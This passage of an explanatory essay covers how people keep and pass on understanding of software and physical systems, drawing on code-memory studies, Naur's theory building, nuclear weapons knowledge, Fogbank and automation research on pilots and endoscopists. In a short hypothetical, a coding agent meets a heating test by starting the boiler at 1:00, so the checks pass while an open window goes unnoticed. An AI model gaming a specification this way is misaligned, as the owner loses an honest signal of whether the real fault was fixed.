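All these remedies assume that someone will need to understand the program later, which may not be true if an AI system can also repair and extend it. One student in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues asked why anyone should bother to learn it if the AI could do the building.

The question is fair, since the homeowner doesn't study her boiler if a good engineer lives nearby, and an AI system that repairs programs well would be a very convenient engineer. The extension task also gives the student some support, because people who understood their code poorly added features about as well as the others, even without the agent. AI models have improved since then, so they should need help with fewer repairs.

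People can also check a result without knowing how the AI produced it. One writer in the review argues that programmers needn't trust the AI's code, because they can test it against a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. The homeowner could require that the house be at 20 °C by seven and never fall below 16 °C, and have the program send her an alert if either condition isn't met.

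This causes the most trouble when the AI can't find the fault. Six of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed described getting stuck in a loop of pasting in an error message, receiving new code, and getting another error. They spent time on this without understanding the problem any better. People in the Trio experiment who relied on the chatbot for repairs had a similar experience, though with a model that is now old. Better models will get stuck less often, but when one does, the owner will face a harder fault with less practice at finding faults.

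An AI system may also lack the reasons behind the program it is repairing. One writer compared the end of an AI session to a senior engineer leaving. The engineer's reasons survive in messages and colleagues' memories, but whatever the AI worked out is lost unless somebody saved it. Written reasons would help here too, and the AI could read them as easily as a person.

A specification also has gaps, so an AI can satisfy it in a way the owner wouldn't want. Suppose somebody leaves a window open, the house no longer reaches 20 °C by seven, and the homeowner asks the agent to fix it. The agent starts the heating at 1:00. The house is warm at seven, the tests pass, and no alert arrives, but the homeowner knows roughly when the heating should start, so she notices the early start and looks for the cause.

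She caught this without reading any of the code, because she understood the house. Without that understanding, her neighbour would have missed the mistake and kept losing heat to the garden, even with the same agent and tests. A mistake in her program means a cold breakfast or a larger bill, so she can reasonably leave the 200 lines to the AI and spend her time on the heat balance. A programmer whose product is the code itself has no separate system to understand, so she has to know at least how the code's main parts depend on one another to notice a wrong repair that passes the tests.

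## Keeping the understanding over months and years

The homeowner caught the agent's bad repair because she still remembered roughly when the heating should start. Two winters later she may have forgotten. People often come back to a system after weeks or months away, but researchers have rarely measured what those people still know. Oertel and colleagues checked 95 experiments from a review of research on how well people understand code and found none that tested people on code they had written themselves. A few other studies have asked programmers what they remember.

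### How much programmers think they forget

Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, wrote to 722 people who had recently edited programs in ten open-source projects. Of the 78 who replied, they kept the answers of 60. Each person named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they still knew it, from 1 (barely its purpose) to 9 (its purpose, use and structure). The researchers treated these ratings as percentages from 10% to 90%, and took the date of each person's last change from the project's history.

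They compared the ratings with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published in 1885:

R = e^(−t/s)

Here *R* is the share a person still remembers after *t* days, and *s* is the strength of the memory, also in days. A larger *s* means slower forgetting. Each rating gives a value for *s*. For example, someone who rates a file at 50% after 45 days has an *s* of 45 / ln 2, or about 65.

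That was also the median for the 27 people who had changed their file on only one day. With an *s* of 65, the curve gives 63% after 30 days, half after 45 days, and 6% after 180 days. The last figure is lower than anyone could have answered, because the scale started at 10%. The ratings of those 27 people can be set beside the curve:

| Familiarity rating | People | Average days since they changed the file | Curve at that many days |
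|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 9 | 87% |
| 70% | 1 | 10 | 86% |
| 60% | 1 | 25 | 68% |
| 50% | 2 | 58 | 41% |
| 40% | 3 | 52 | 45% |
| 30% | 6 | 71 | 34% |
| 20% | 8 | 147 | 10% |
| 10% | 4 | 206 | 4% |

The match is fairly close for the first two or three months, but the researchers got the 65 from these same ratings, so some agreement was bound to appear. Each person also gave only one rating of one file, so someone who rated a file at 20% after five months might have given it a low rating the day after writing it.

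The curve is badly wrong for people who kept coming back to a file. One developer who had worked on a file on 11 separate days rated their familiarity with it at 80% after 299 days away, when the curve predicts 1%. Across all 60 people, familiarity had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the number of days they had worked on the file and 0.55 with the share of its lines they had written. (A value of 1 would mean that both measures put people in the same order, and 0 would mean no tendency either way.) In a later summary, *Program Comprehension and Developers' Memory* (2019), the researchers wrote that the curve seems to apply only when a developer wrote the file in one session.

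Repeated work probably strengthens memory. But developers may also return most often to the files they already know best, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

### What they can still answer

Those figures are all based on people's opinions of their own memory. Krüger and Hebig (2020), in *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, tested memory directly by interviewing 17 experienced developers about systems they had worked on. The interviewer chose which files to ask about, and the developers answered without seeing the code. Afterwards, the interviewer and developer opened the system together and marked the answers.

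On average, 80% of the answers were correct. The developers did well on the structure of the system, what a file was for, and which data it changed. They did worse, averaging between 55% and 75%, on the details of individual methods (named pieces of code within a file), such as what information a method needs or returns. Fewer than half of the answers about a file's size or the date of its last change were right. The earlier survey excluded nine replies because the person was far off about the file's length. These results cast some doubt on that check, since people can know a file well without knowing how long it is.

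Krüger and Hebig found no significant link between the time since a developer last edited a file and the developer's score on questions about its code. They could test this only for the code questions, because a project's history doesn't record when somebody last thought about its overall structure.

They also asked the developers to rate their own knowledge at the start and after each group of questions. By the end, one had raised the rating by 5 points, eight had not changed it, and the others had lowered it. The average fall was 13.75 points, according to the paper. This was probably not the illusion of explanatory depth wearing off, because the developers were getting most of the answers right and their first ratings were closer to their scores than their last ones. Four of them said they had relied on gut feeling. The ratings had no significant correlation with the scores, although with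 17 people the researchers could have detected only a strong one.

So a developer could rate their memory of a file at 30% after ten weeks and still answer most of an interviewer's questions about the system it belongs to. Someone who remembers what a file is for but would have to look up how each piece works has forgotten most of the details but still knows much of what the interviews tested. The people interviewed also knew whole systems they had helped build, whereas the 65-day figure comes from people who had worked on a file on only one day. The survey found that developers remembered a file better when they had worked on it repeatedly and when they had written a large share of its code.

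The interviews may also overstate how well developers remember their code. Eleven of the 17 systems had fewer than 10,000 lines, which left less to remember, and eight had only one active developer, so nobody else was changing the code. The developers helped to mark their own answers and could have guessed some of them. For example, one question asked which errors a method could raise, and most of the methods raised none. The test for an effect of time used only 46 pairs of scores, so it could have missed a mild decline. Scores on method details did fall slightly with time, though by no more than chance could explain.

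Neither result necessarily applies to a million-line program with 50 people working on it. The interviews are better evidence of what people know, because somebody checked the answers. But they don't show how long people take to forget, since each person was tested only once.

### Coming back after weeks away

To measure forgetting directly, researchers have to test the same people more than once. In *How Explicit Feature Traces Did Not Impact Developers' Memory*, Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues did this to find out whether people remember code better when labels mark which feature each part belongs to. Participants studied one part of a program for photos and other media, then answered the same three multiple-choice questions about its features and bugs at intervals of about two weeks.

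Of the 49 initial participants, 19 answered the first memory test and only eight answered all three. Most scores lay between 60% and 80%, with no clear decline, and the labels made no visible difference. The researchers called this a null result. People who felt they had forgotten everything may have stopped replying, and answering the same questions again may have refreshed the memories of those who stayed. The questions were about features and bugs, which people may remember better than individual lines of code.

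Fekete and Porkoláb (2023), in *Field Experiment of the Memory Retention of Programmers Regarding Source Code*, waited longer and gave people a programming task. Students had to make a small program treat capital and lower-case letters the same in certain labels. The researchers supplied the new code, so the students only had to find the one line to change. Two months later, 16 of them repeated the task without advance warning.

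All 12 students with both times on record were faster the second time, and their average fell from about 25 minutes to 10. Yet when the researchers showed them a list of 30 names and asked which had appeared in the program, they picked about as many wrong names as right ones. Several wrote that they don't usually remember exact names but do remember how code is organised.

This agrees with the interviews about which knowledge lasts. It is weaker evidence about working understanding, because a student who remembers roughly where the line was can find it again without understanding the rest. The second session also had no group doing the task for the first time, so some of the improvement may have come from two more months of programming.

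### When the system changes and the memory does not

These repeated tests always covered the same code. Systems in use keep changing, so a person's knowledge can become wrong even if they forget nothing. This drift needs a different remedy from forgetting.

Suppose the homeowner rents out her house for six months while she is abroad. When she returns, she still remembers that it loses 150 watts per degree, but her tenant has fitted an open vent in the kitchen and the house now loses 170. Her 5 kW boiler can keep the house at 20 °C only down to about −9 °C outside, but she still expects it to do so down to −13 °C. Because she remembers the old figure, she has no reason to measure the heat loss again, as she would have done if she had forgotten it.

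A good memory can therefore leave someone with more false beliefs. Suppose that other programmers change 5% of a program each month, and that people are as likely to remember the changed parts as the rest. After *m* months, the share of the program that a person remembers wrongly is

R × (1 − 0.95^m)

After six months, a programmer with a perfect memory is wrong about 26% of the program. A colleague who forgets at the rate of the 65-day curve remembers only 6% of it, so he is wrong about less than 2%. He knows far less than she does, but he will look things up before he changes anything, while she may not.

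(The 5% is invented, and real changes fall unevenly. A team may rewrite one part every week and leave another alone for years.)

Drift also makes forgetting harder to study. In *Breaks and Code Quality*, Amoroso d'Aragona, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) planned to test whether programmers in open-source projects write worse code after a long break. They pointed out that mistakes after a break might come from misreading what others had changed in the meantime rather than from forgetting. To separate the two causes, they proposed recording how many lines others had modified while each programmer was away. The paper presents only the plan, without results.

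The survey of 60 developers has the same difficulty. It counted a line as a developer's own if they were the last to edit it, so a file that colleagues had largely rewritten would show a low share of own code. Developers could be less familiar with files with a low share because colleagues had since changed the code, or because they had written less of it in the first place.

In the survey, people who reported tracking others' changes rated their familiarity no higher, with a correlation of 0.04. Krüger and colleagues suspected that people had understood "tracking" in different ways. Some may have studied each change, while others may only have read the notifications. They would have expected real study to help, because it is a form of repetition. Following changes may still help, but people who merely receive the notifications can't count on them to keep their knowledge up to date.

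### An upkeep routine

In the earlier calculation, the homeowner allowed an hour a year to keep her knowledge of the heating fresh. These studies give some guidance on how to use that hour.

She should try to remember how the parts fit together and what each one is for. All 17 developers in the interviews thought it important to know their system's structure from memory, and they recalled structure and purpose best. These are also the most useful things to remember, because she can often work out a forgotten detail from them, such as the house's heat loss per degree. Once a year she can draw the system from memory and compare the drawing with the pipes.

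She should keep details such as the boiler's pressure and the extractor fan's setting on paper, where she can look them up. The evidence for this is moderately good, since people recalled details less well in both the interviews and the two-month experiment. The 37 developers surveyed in *To Memorize or to Document* thought every type of knowledge they were asked about should be documented, but the survey collected opinions and did not test the practice. She should also date her notes, because a written figure can go out of date just as a remembered one can.

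It is less clear how well developers remember their reasons. The interviewers asked what a file was for, but not why the developer had built it that way or what they had tried first. *Virtual Laboratories*, an essay on scientific computing, imagines having unlimited time to question the people who wrote an old program. It predicts that they would have forgotten most of the answers, having made few notes or none. This is an experienced writer's untested judgement, but writing down a reason takes only a minute, so she should try to remember why she fitted the fan and make a note of it as well.

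The best way to revisit a part is probably to do some work on it. Besides the correlation of 0.67, there is a pilot experiment with four programmers in *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (Ünal, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022). All four did one task on the first day and a harder one on the eighth, and two of them did extra tasks on the same program in between.

| | First task | Extra tasks | Final task | Final as a share of first |
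|---|---|---|---|---|
| With extra work | 136 min | 95 min | 73 min | 54% |
| With extra work | 223 min | 181 min | 99 min | 44% |
| Without | 235 min | none | 175 min | 74% |
| Without | 299 min | none | 229 min | 77% |

The two people with extra work had been faster from the start, so their final times alone prove little. They also improved more relative to their own first times, but with four people this could easily be chance, and trouble installing the software had slowed the first task.

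Practice can also take more time than it saves. The first two spent 95 and 181 minutes on the extra tasks. If they had improved only as much as the others, they would have needed roughly 30 and 70 minutes more for the final task. The extra tasks would not have been worth doing purely as practice for one later task, but practice adds no work if somebody has to do the tasks anyway. So the homeowner might bleed the radiators herself this autumn instead of asking the engineer to do it during his visit. In a team, a manager can give a routine repair to the person whose knowledge of that part is fading, and accept that it will take longer than if the expert did it.

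Routine jobs won't maintain her knowledge of repairs she hardly ever needs, so she has to rehearse those on purpose. This is an inference from the benefits of repeated work, and none of these studies tested it. Rehearsal makes most sense for jobs where a delay does a lot of damage. The students who returned after two months needed about ten minutes to find their way again, which is fine at a desk but would be expensive with water pouring through a ceiling. She should close and reopen the water shutoff valve once a year, and use her card to practise restoring the boiler's pressure, since her manual skill may fade along with her memory.

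After somebody else changes the system, she should test her model again. This is also an inference, but it follows from what drift is, since practising from memory can't reveal that the house has changed. One steady night at 0 °C is enough for the test. She writes down her prediction of 3 kW before looking at the meter, reads 3.4 kW, and goes looking for the vent. A programmer can run the same kind of check after a colleague or a coding agent edits a file, reading the list of edits first to see where to test.

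How often to do all this is mostly guesswork. The number of changes is a better guide to when to retest than the 65-day curve, which describes how familiar people felt with files they had worked on for a day. A house that nobody has altered may need one reading each winter, to catch damp insulation or an ageing boiler, while a program that ten people edit may need a test every week.

She can also let herself forget some things. If she could relearn the controller's menus from her notes in half an hour, and needs them once every five years, then practicing for ten minutes a year would take 50 minutes over those five years and save her only 30. She is better off forgetting the menus and keeping the notes where she can find them.

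## Handing understanding on, and recovering it when the builders have gone

The homeowner can get by with sparse notes because she already knows the system. Suppose she sells the house. The buyer gets her notes, the heating and the 200-line program, and within a year he wants to change something she never wrote about. Programmers often face this problem, because they inherit systems from people who have left.

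### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that notes would never be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In Naur's example from Newton's mechanics, a student who knows that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have the theory until she can see how it applies to pendulums and planets, and can recognise similar cases herself.

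According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece deals with and why each piece is the way it is. They can also work out a good way to change the program when somebody wants something new. The homeowner can do all this for her heating. She knows that one number in her program stands for the heat lost through the walls, roof and windows, and she knows why she fitted the bathroom fan. If the buyer asks about putting a tumble dryer in the spare room, she can warn him about mould, because she sealed the draughts there too.

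Her notes don't mention dryers, but she can answer because she sees that a dryer, like a shower, puts damp air into a sealed room. Naur thought that changing a program well always depends on noticing such similarities.

### A team with all the documents

His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer. Group B started with group A's annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and a contract under which group A would advise them.

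Group B planned how to add the new features and sent the plans to group A for review. In several major cases, the plans did not use facilities that were already in the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Instead, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

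With this help, group B got the compiler they wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without advice from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's other example is a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting during its design. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had documents and full guidance, but regularly got into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

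In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. People find this out when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Storey's students couldn't explain their own design halfway through a course, so their program was nearly dead in this sense before they had finished it. A new team revives a program by rebuilding its theory, and Naur claimed that nobody can do this from the documents alone.

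### Can anyone write the theory down?

Naur based this claim on an argument as well as on the two cases. A programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Nobody can state the criteria for such resemblances, he argued, any more than for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes, so nobody can put the theory into rules. He also borrowed Ryle's point that if acting intelligently always meant following rules, people would need more rules for following the first ones, and so on without end.

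This shows that documents need a capable reader, but such a reader may still be able to get the theory from them. If the homeowner's note is only "run the fan after a shower", it won't help with the dryer. A note like "I sealed the draughts, so anything that makes the air damp needs a fan" covers the dryer too, as long as the buyer realises that dryers make the air damp. A written reason can therefore apply to cases its author never thought of, though the reader needs some knowledge of the world to apply it.

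Naur's comparison with faces also suggests a remedy he didn't discuss. People learn to recognise faces and tunes from examples, so group A could have left group B a collection of past changes to the compiler, including rejected ones, with the reason for each decision.

In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics, a programmer with more than 20 years' experience, makes a related objection. He or she argues that a theory exists partly in people's heads and partly in the code, the documents and the running system, so whoever inherits those gets some of the theory too. On this view, group B had most of the information but didn't know which parts mattered for what they wanted to do. If the compiler offered simple ways to add new features, somebody should have been able to write a guide to them.

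Naur's case fits this reading at least as well as his own, because the documents described the facilities that group B overlooked. The case also lacks a comparison group that had a better guide, or several months with the code before it had to propose anything. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Naur's, that even very full documents often fail to pass on a theory.

Tests convey different information from reasons. If the homeowner leaves the buyer her alert for when the house falls below 16 °C, he'll learn that a change has broken something she cared about, but he won't learn why. The alert also covers only a failure she anticipated. If he describes a plan to her, she can object, as group A did, and correct a mistake that neither of them would have thought to write about.

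### Bomb designers and their judgement

People who build physical things have the same difficulty. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, which people have but have not put into words or equations. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, this knowledge would be lost when they died, and anyone who wanted the weapons later would partly have to reinvent them.

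Some of the evidence comes from the first atomic bombs. According to the version of the article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Robert Oppenheimer thought in May 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for his Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, but by 1945 the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. Much of their work was on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

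MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25% of it. They used judgement to decide which parts of a simulation to trust. One designer tried to write this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't. New designers learned by working with senior ones, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

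One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. If each works for 20 years after ten years of training, keeping the number at 50 requires 2.5 newly trained designers a year. That means having 25 people in training at any time, even if none drops out. A laboratory that stopped recruiting would still have plenty of experienced people for years, and when it noticed a shortage, it would need a decade to train replacements.

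The third kind of evidence is the spread of the bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, by Mackenzie and Spinardi, reports that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

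Each of these has another possible explanation. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. The designers were judging the value of their own expertise, at a time when many of them worried about a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strong but not conclusive. They accept that later builders benefit from the earlier programmes and from experience in related industries, and that somebody might find a simpler way to build a crude weapon.

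### Making Fogbank again

A US weapons programme later had this problem with Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. Production stopped in the 1990s, and by 2000 only a small pilot plant remained. That year the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, found that the agency no longer knew how to make it. The original staff had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost everyone with expertise in making the material had retired or left.

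The NNSA saw the risk and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute for Fogbank. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency moved money away from the pilot plant after 2003 and restored some in 2004. It shelved the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency warned that this assumption is often wrong.

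In March 2007, the NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article from a Los Alamos journal, which explained that staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. The new plant's Fogbank was purer than the old, but the warheads needed the missing impurity, so the NNSA had to revise the process to put it back.

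The original makers probably didn't know that the impurity mattered. Their process happened to produce it and the warheads worked, much as manioc growers could make a poisonous root safe without knowing about cyanide. If they didn't know, even a perfect handover would have left this fact out. But with so few records, somebody may have known and never written it down.

The NNSA rejected the auditors' description and denied forgetting the recipe, in a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that it had faced the usual challenges of starting to produce a complex material, which retirements had made harder, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Both accounts could be largely true, since people can have the recipe for a material and still be unable to make it.

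Lost knowledge accounts for only part of the $69 million. GAO mostly blamed poor management, and pointed out that the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the whole programme.

### The truck factor

Before anyone leaves, a team can estimate how badly departures would hurt it. Programmers call the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project its truck factor, from the idea of a truck hitting them.

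*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) uses editing histories to calculate the truck factors of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The method first identifies each file's main authors, based on who created the file and who has changed it since. It then removes the person who is a main author of the most files, then the next, until more than half the files have no main author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

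In an invented project with ten files, Ana is the only main author of four, Ben of two and Carla of two, and Ana and Ben share the other two. If Ana leaves, four files have no main author. If Ben leaves too, the number rises to eight, so the truck factor is two.

The truck factor was two or less in 65% of the projects. The researchers also surveyed developers and got answers from 67 projects. In 84% of the valid answers, the developers at least partly agreed that the method had correctly identified the main authors, but only 53% were at least partly positive about the truck factor. The method therefore seems better at finding the main authors than at predicting whether a project would stall without them. A project might keep going without Ben, for example, because his colleagues have read his files carefully or because the files are easy to learn.

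Coding agents could cause the opposite error, because a project's history may credit Ana with code that an agent wrote and she barely read. A manager can check whether Carla understands one of Ana's files by asking her to make a small change to it while Ana is on holiday. If Carla can't, the team can still ask Ana to fill the gap.

### Handing a system over

Naur compared teaching someone the theory of a program to teaching them to write or play an instrument. Newcomers have to do the work themselves, guided by someone who already has the theory. So the homeowner would do better to spend a few evenings working through the buyer's own plans with them than writing a longer manual.

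On the first evening, she shows him round the heating and he explains it back to her. After that, he proposes changes before she gives any advice. When he says he wants the dryer in the spare room, she asks where the damp air will go. If she had started by reciting her rules about damp, she might never have thought of dryers. Now she knows the notes have a gap and can fill it.

She should also tell him what the system doesn't deal with. Her program doesn't account for wind, for example, so the house may still be cold at seven after a windy night. Later she can plant a harmless fault for him to find, and then let him make a change alone while he can still phone her.

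Her notes should cover her reasons for the unusual features, but can leave out what any heating engineer would know. Four two-hour evenings take 16 hours of their combined time, which is worthwhile for the sealed draughts, the fan and the program, but not for an ordinary boiler.

Cases like Fogbank show why people who hand over a manufacturing process need to record more than their own understanding of why it works. They can keep samples of the raw materials and of a good finished product, note the suppliers and cleaning methods, and measure properties that the specification doesn't mention. A later team could then compare its product with the old one and find a difference that the original makers never thought important. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes left behind at Rocky Flats, another weapons plant, which made plutonium cores from 1952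 to 1989. The boxes include laboratory notebooks and welding procedures as well as reports.

### Reviving a system, or starting again

Suppose instead that the homeowner has moved abroad and doesn't answer her phone. The buyer should first look for anyone else who knows part of the system, such as the engineer who serviced the boiler. Naur thought a new team would rarely have to start with no knowledge of the old theory.

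Then he should leave everything running and, for a few weeks, record the outside temperature, the meter readings and the time the heating starts. He can work out the heat loss per degree from one steady night and use it to predict the heat loss on the next cold night. Once his predictions are reliable, he can try small changes that he knows how to reverse.

He should assume that any odd feature has a purpose until he finds out what it does. The bathroom fan looks like a waste of heat, just as the impurity in Fogbank must have looked like a defect. Before removing the fan, he can switch it off for a week in winter and watch for condensation.

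Naur advised against reviving dead programs except in unusual circumstances. He thought that a new team would find it slow and frustrating to build a theory around somebody else's code, and might end up with one that didn't fit it. He would rather throw the code away and let the team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more and possibly less. He gave no figures, and the answer depends on how often the new owner will need to change the system:

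changes needed to justify a rebuild = (hours to rebuild − hours to revive) / hours saved per change

Suppose the buyer would need three hours to read and test the old program, and eight to write and check his own. If each later change would take an hour and a half in the old program and half an hour in his own, the rebuild will have saved as much time as the extra five hours it took after five changes. If he expects to make only one or two, he should keep the old program.

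The calculation leaves out any useful things the old system does that nobody listed. A rebuild is therefore much safer when the new owner can check the replacement on the real job. The buyer can run his own program for a winter and go back to the old one if the house gets cold. The NNSA couldn't do anything like this, because it had to maintain the warheads without nuclear tests. The Navy preferred Fogbank, which had a test record, and in 2000 nobody could show with computer models that a substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the models had improved, and developing a substitute had become more realistic.

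AI tools could make both options quicker. codepoetics finds that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are very good at following traces of a theory through existing code. But they lack a theory of the program and tend to extend the program in ways that don't fit, much as group B did. This is one programmer's experience, without measurements. To test it properly, researchers could ask newcomers why an old program is built the way it is, give only half of them an AI tool, and have the original builders mark the answers.

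Some of the reasons behind a program aren't in its code. Suppose the homeowner's program has a line that stops the heating from starting before 3:30 on nights above freezing. She added it after an agent started the heating at 1:00, which hid the effect of an open window. With the limit, a serious heat leak leaves the house cold at seven and sets off the alert. An AI tool could tell the buyer what the line does, but might suggest that its purpose is to save fuel. If he believes that and deletes the line, he loses the warning. Before relying on the tool's explanations, he can test it by asking about a few decisions whose reasons are in her notes, without showing it the notes.

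Even if an AI system can write a replacement in ten minutes, the buyer will then own another 200 lines that he hasn't read. Naur recommended starting again because a team that solves the problem for itself ends up with a theory of the solution. To get that benefit, the buyer has to work out how the house gains and loses heat before he asks for any code.

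## Taking over when automation fails

Suppose the buyer does this, and his new program runs the heating for six winters. The house is always warm by seven, so he stops reading the meter. Then the controller breaks on a −10 °C night, and he has to run the boiler by hand. When he asked for the code, he knew how the house gained and lost heat, but he has hardly used that knowledge since.

People who supervise chemical plants and airliners can face the same situation with lives at stake. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why they are often badly prepared for it. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

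### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result that is the opposite of what people expected. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are slow and unreliable. But designers can automate only the work they know how to specify, so the operators must do the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. The operators also have to cope with the designers' mistakes.

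Automation takes away the practice operators need to take over when it fails. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. If the temperature starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has turned a valve too far. He is also likely to be taking over because something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

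Operators need knowledge to find a fault, and they build it up by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubted that they would remember much classroom teaching without practical exercises. She thought that the automated plants of her day might be relying on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that later operators would never get that experience.

Even an expert needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no time for this.

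Asking operators to watch more closely doesn't work well. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

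Operators also can't check every decision of a computer that works faster than they do and weighs more factors. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. It makes little sense to ask this of them if managers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose damp gets into the buyer's insulation, and over several winters the heat loss rises from 150 to 200 watts per degree. On a 0 °C night the boiler now supplies 4 kW instead of 3, and the thermostat still reads 20 °C. He notices nothing until a −10 °C night, when the boiler can't keep the house at that temperature.

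Bainbridge built her argument from other people's studies and from experience in industry, and didn't test it herself. Later researchers have tested parts of it on pilots and doctors.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each had a second pilot who did routine jobs on request but gave no advice.

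The pilots still flew well by hand, though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic aids off. When the group flew an arrival this way, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be chance. They had more trouble in the busy few minutes of abandoning a landing and climbing away. In one of the two hand-flown versions of this exercise, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

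The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows it on a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 could still work the beacon equipment, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight up to date is "flat-out intellectual work".

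The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

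Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed failure, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand with all the aids off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their mental skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing.

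This is plausible, but the experiment tested each pilot only once. Without earlier scores, or a comparison group from less automated aircraft, it can't show that automation caused the errors. Some people may simply be less attentive, so their minds wander more and they navigate worse.

### Endoscopists on the days without AI

Endoscopists provide a before-and-after measurement. They examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

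*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how the same doctors performed without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

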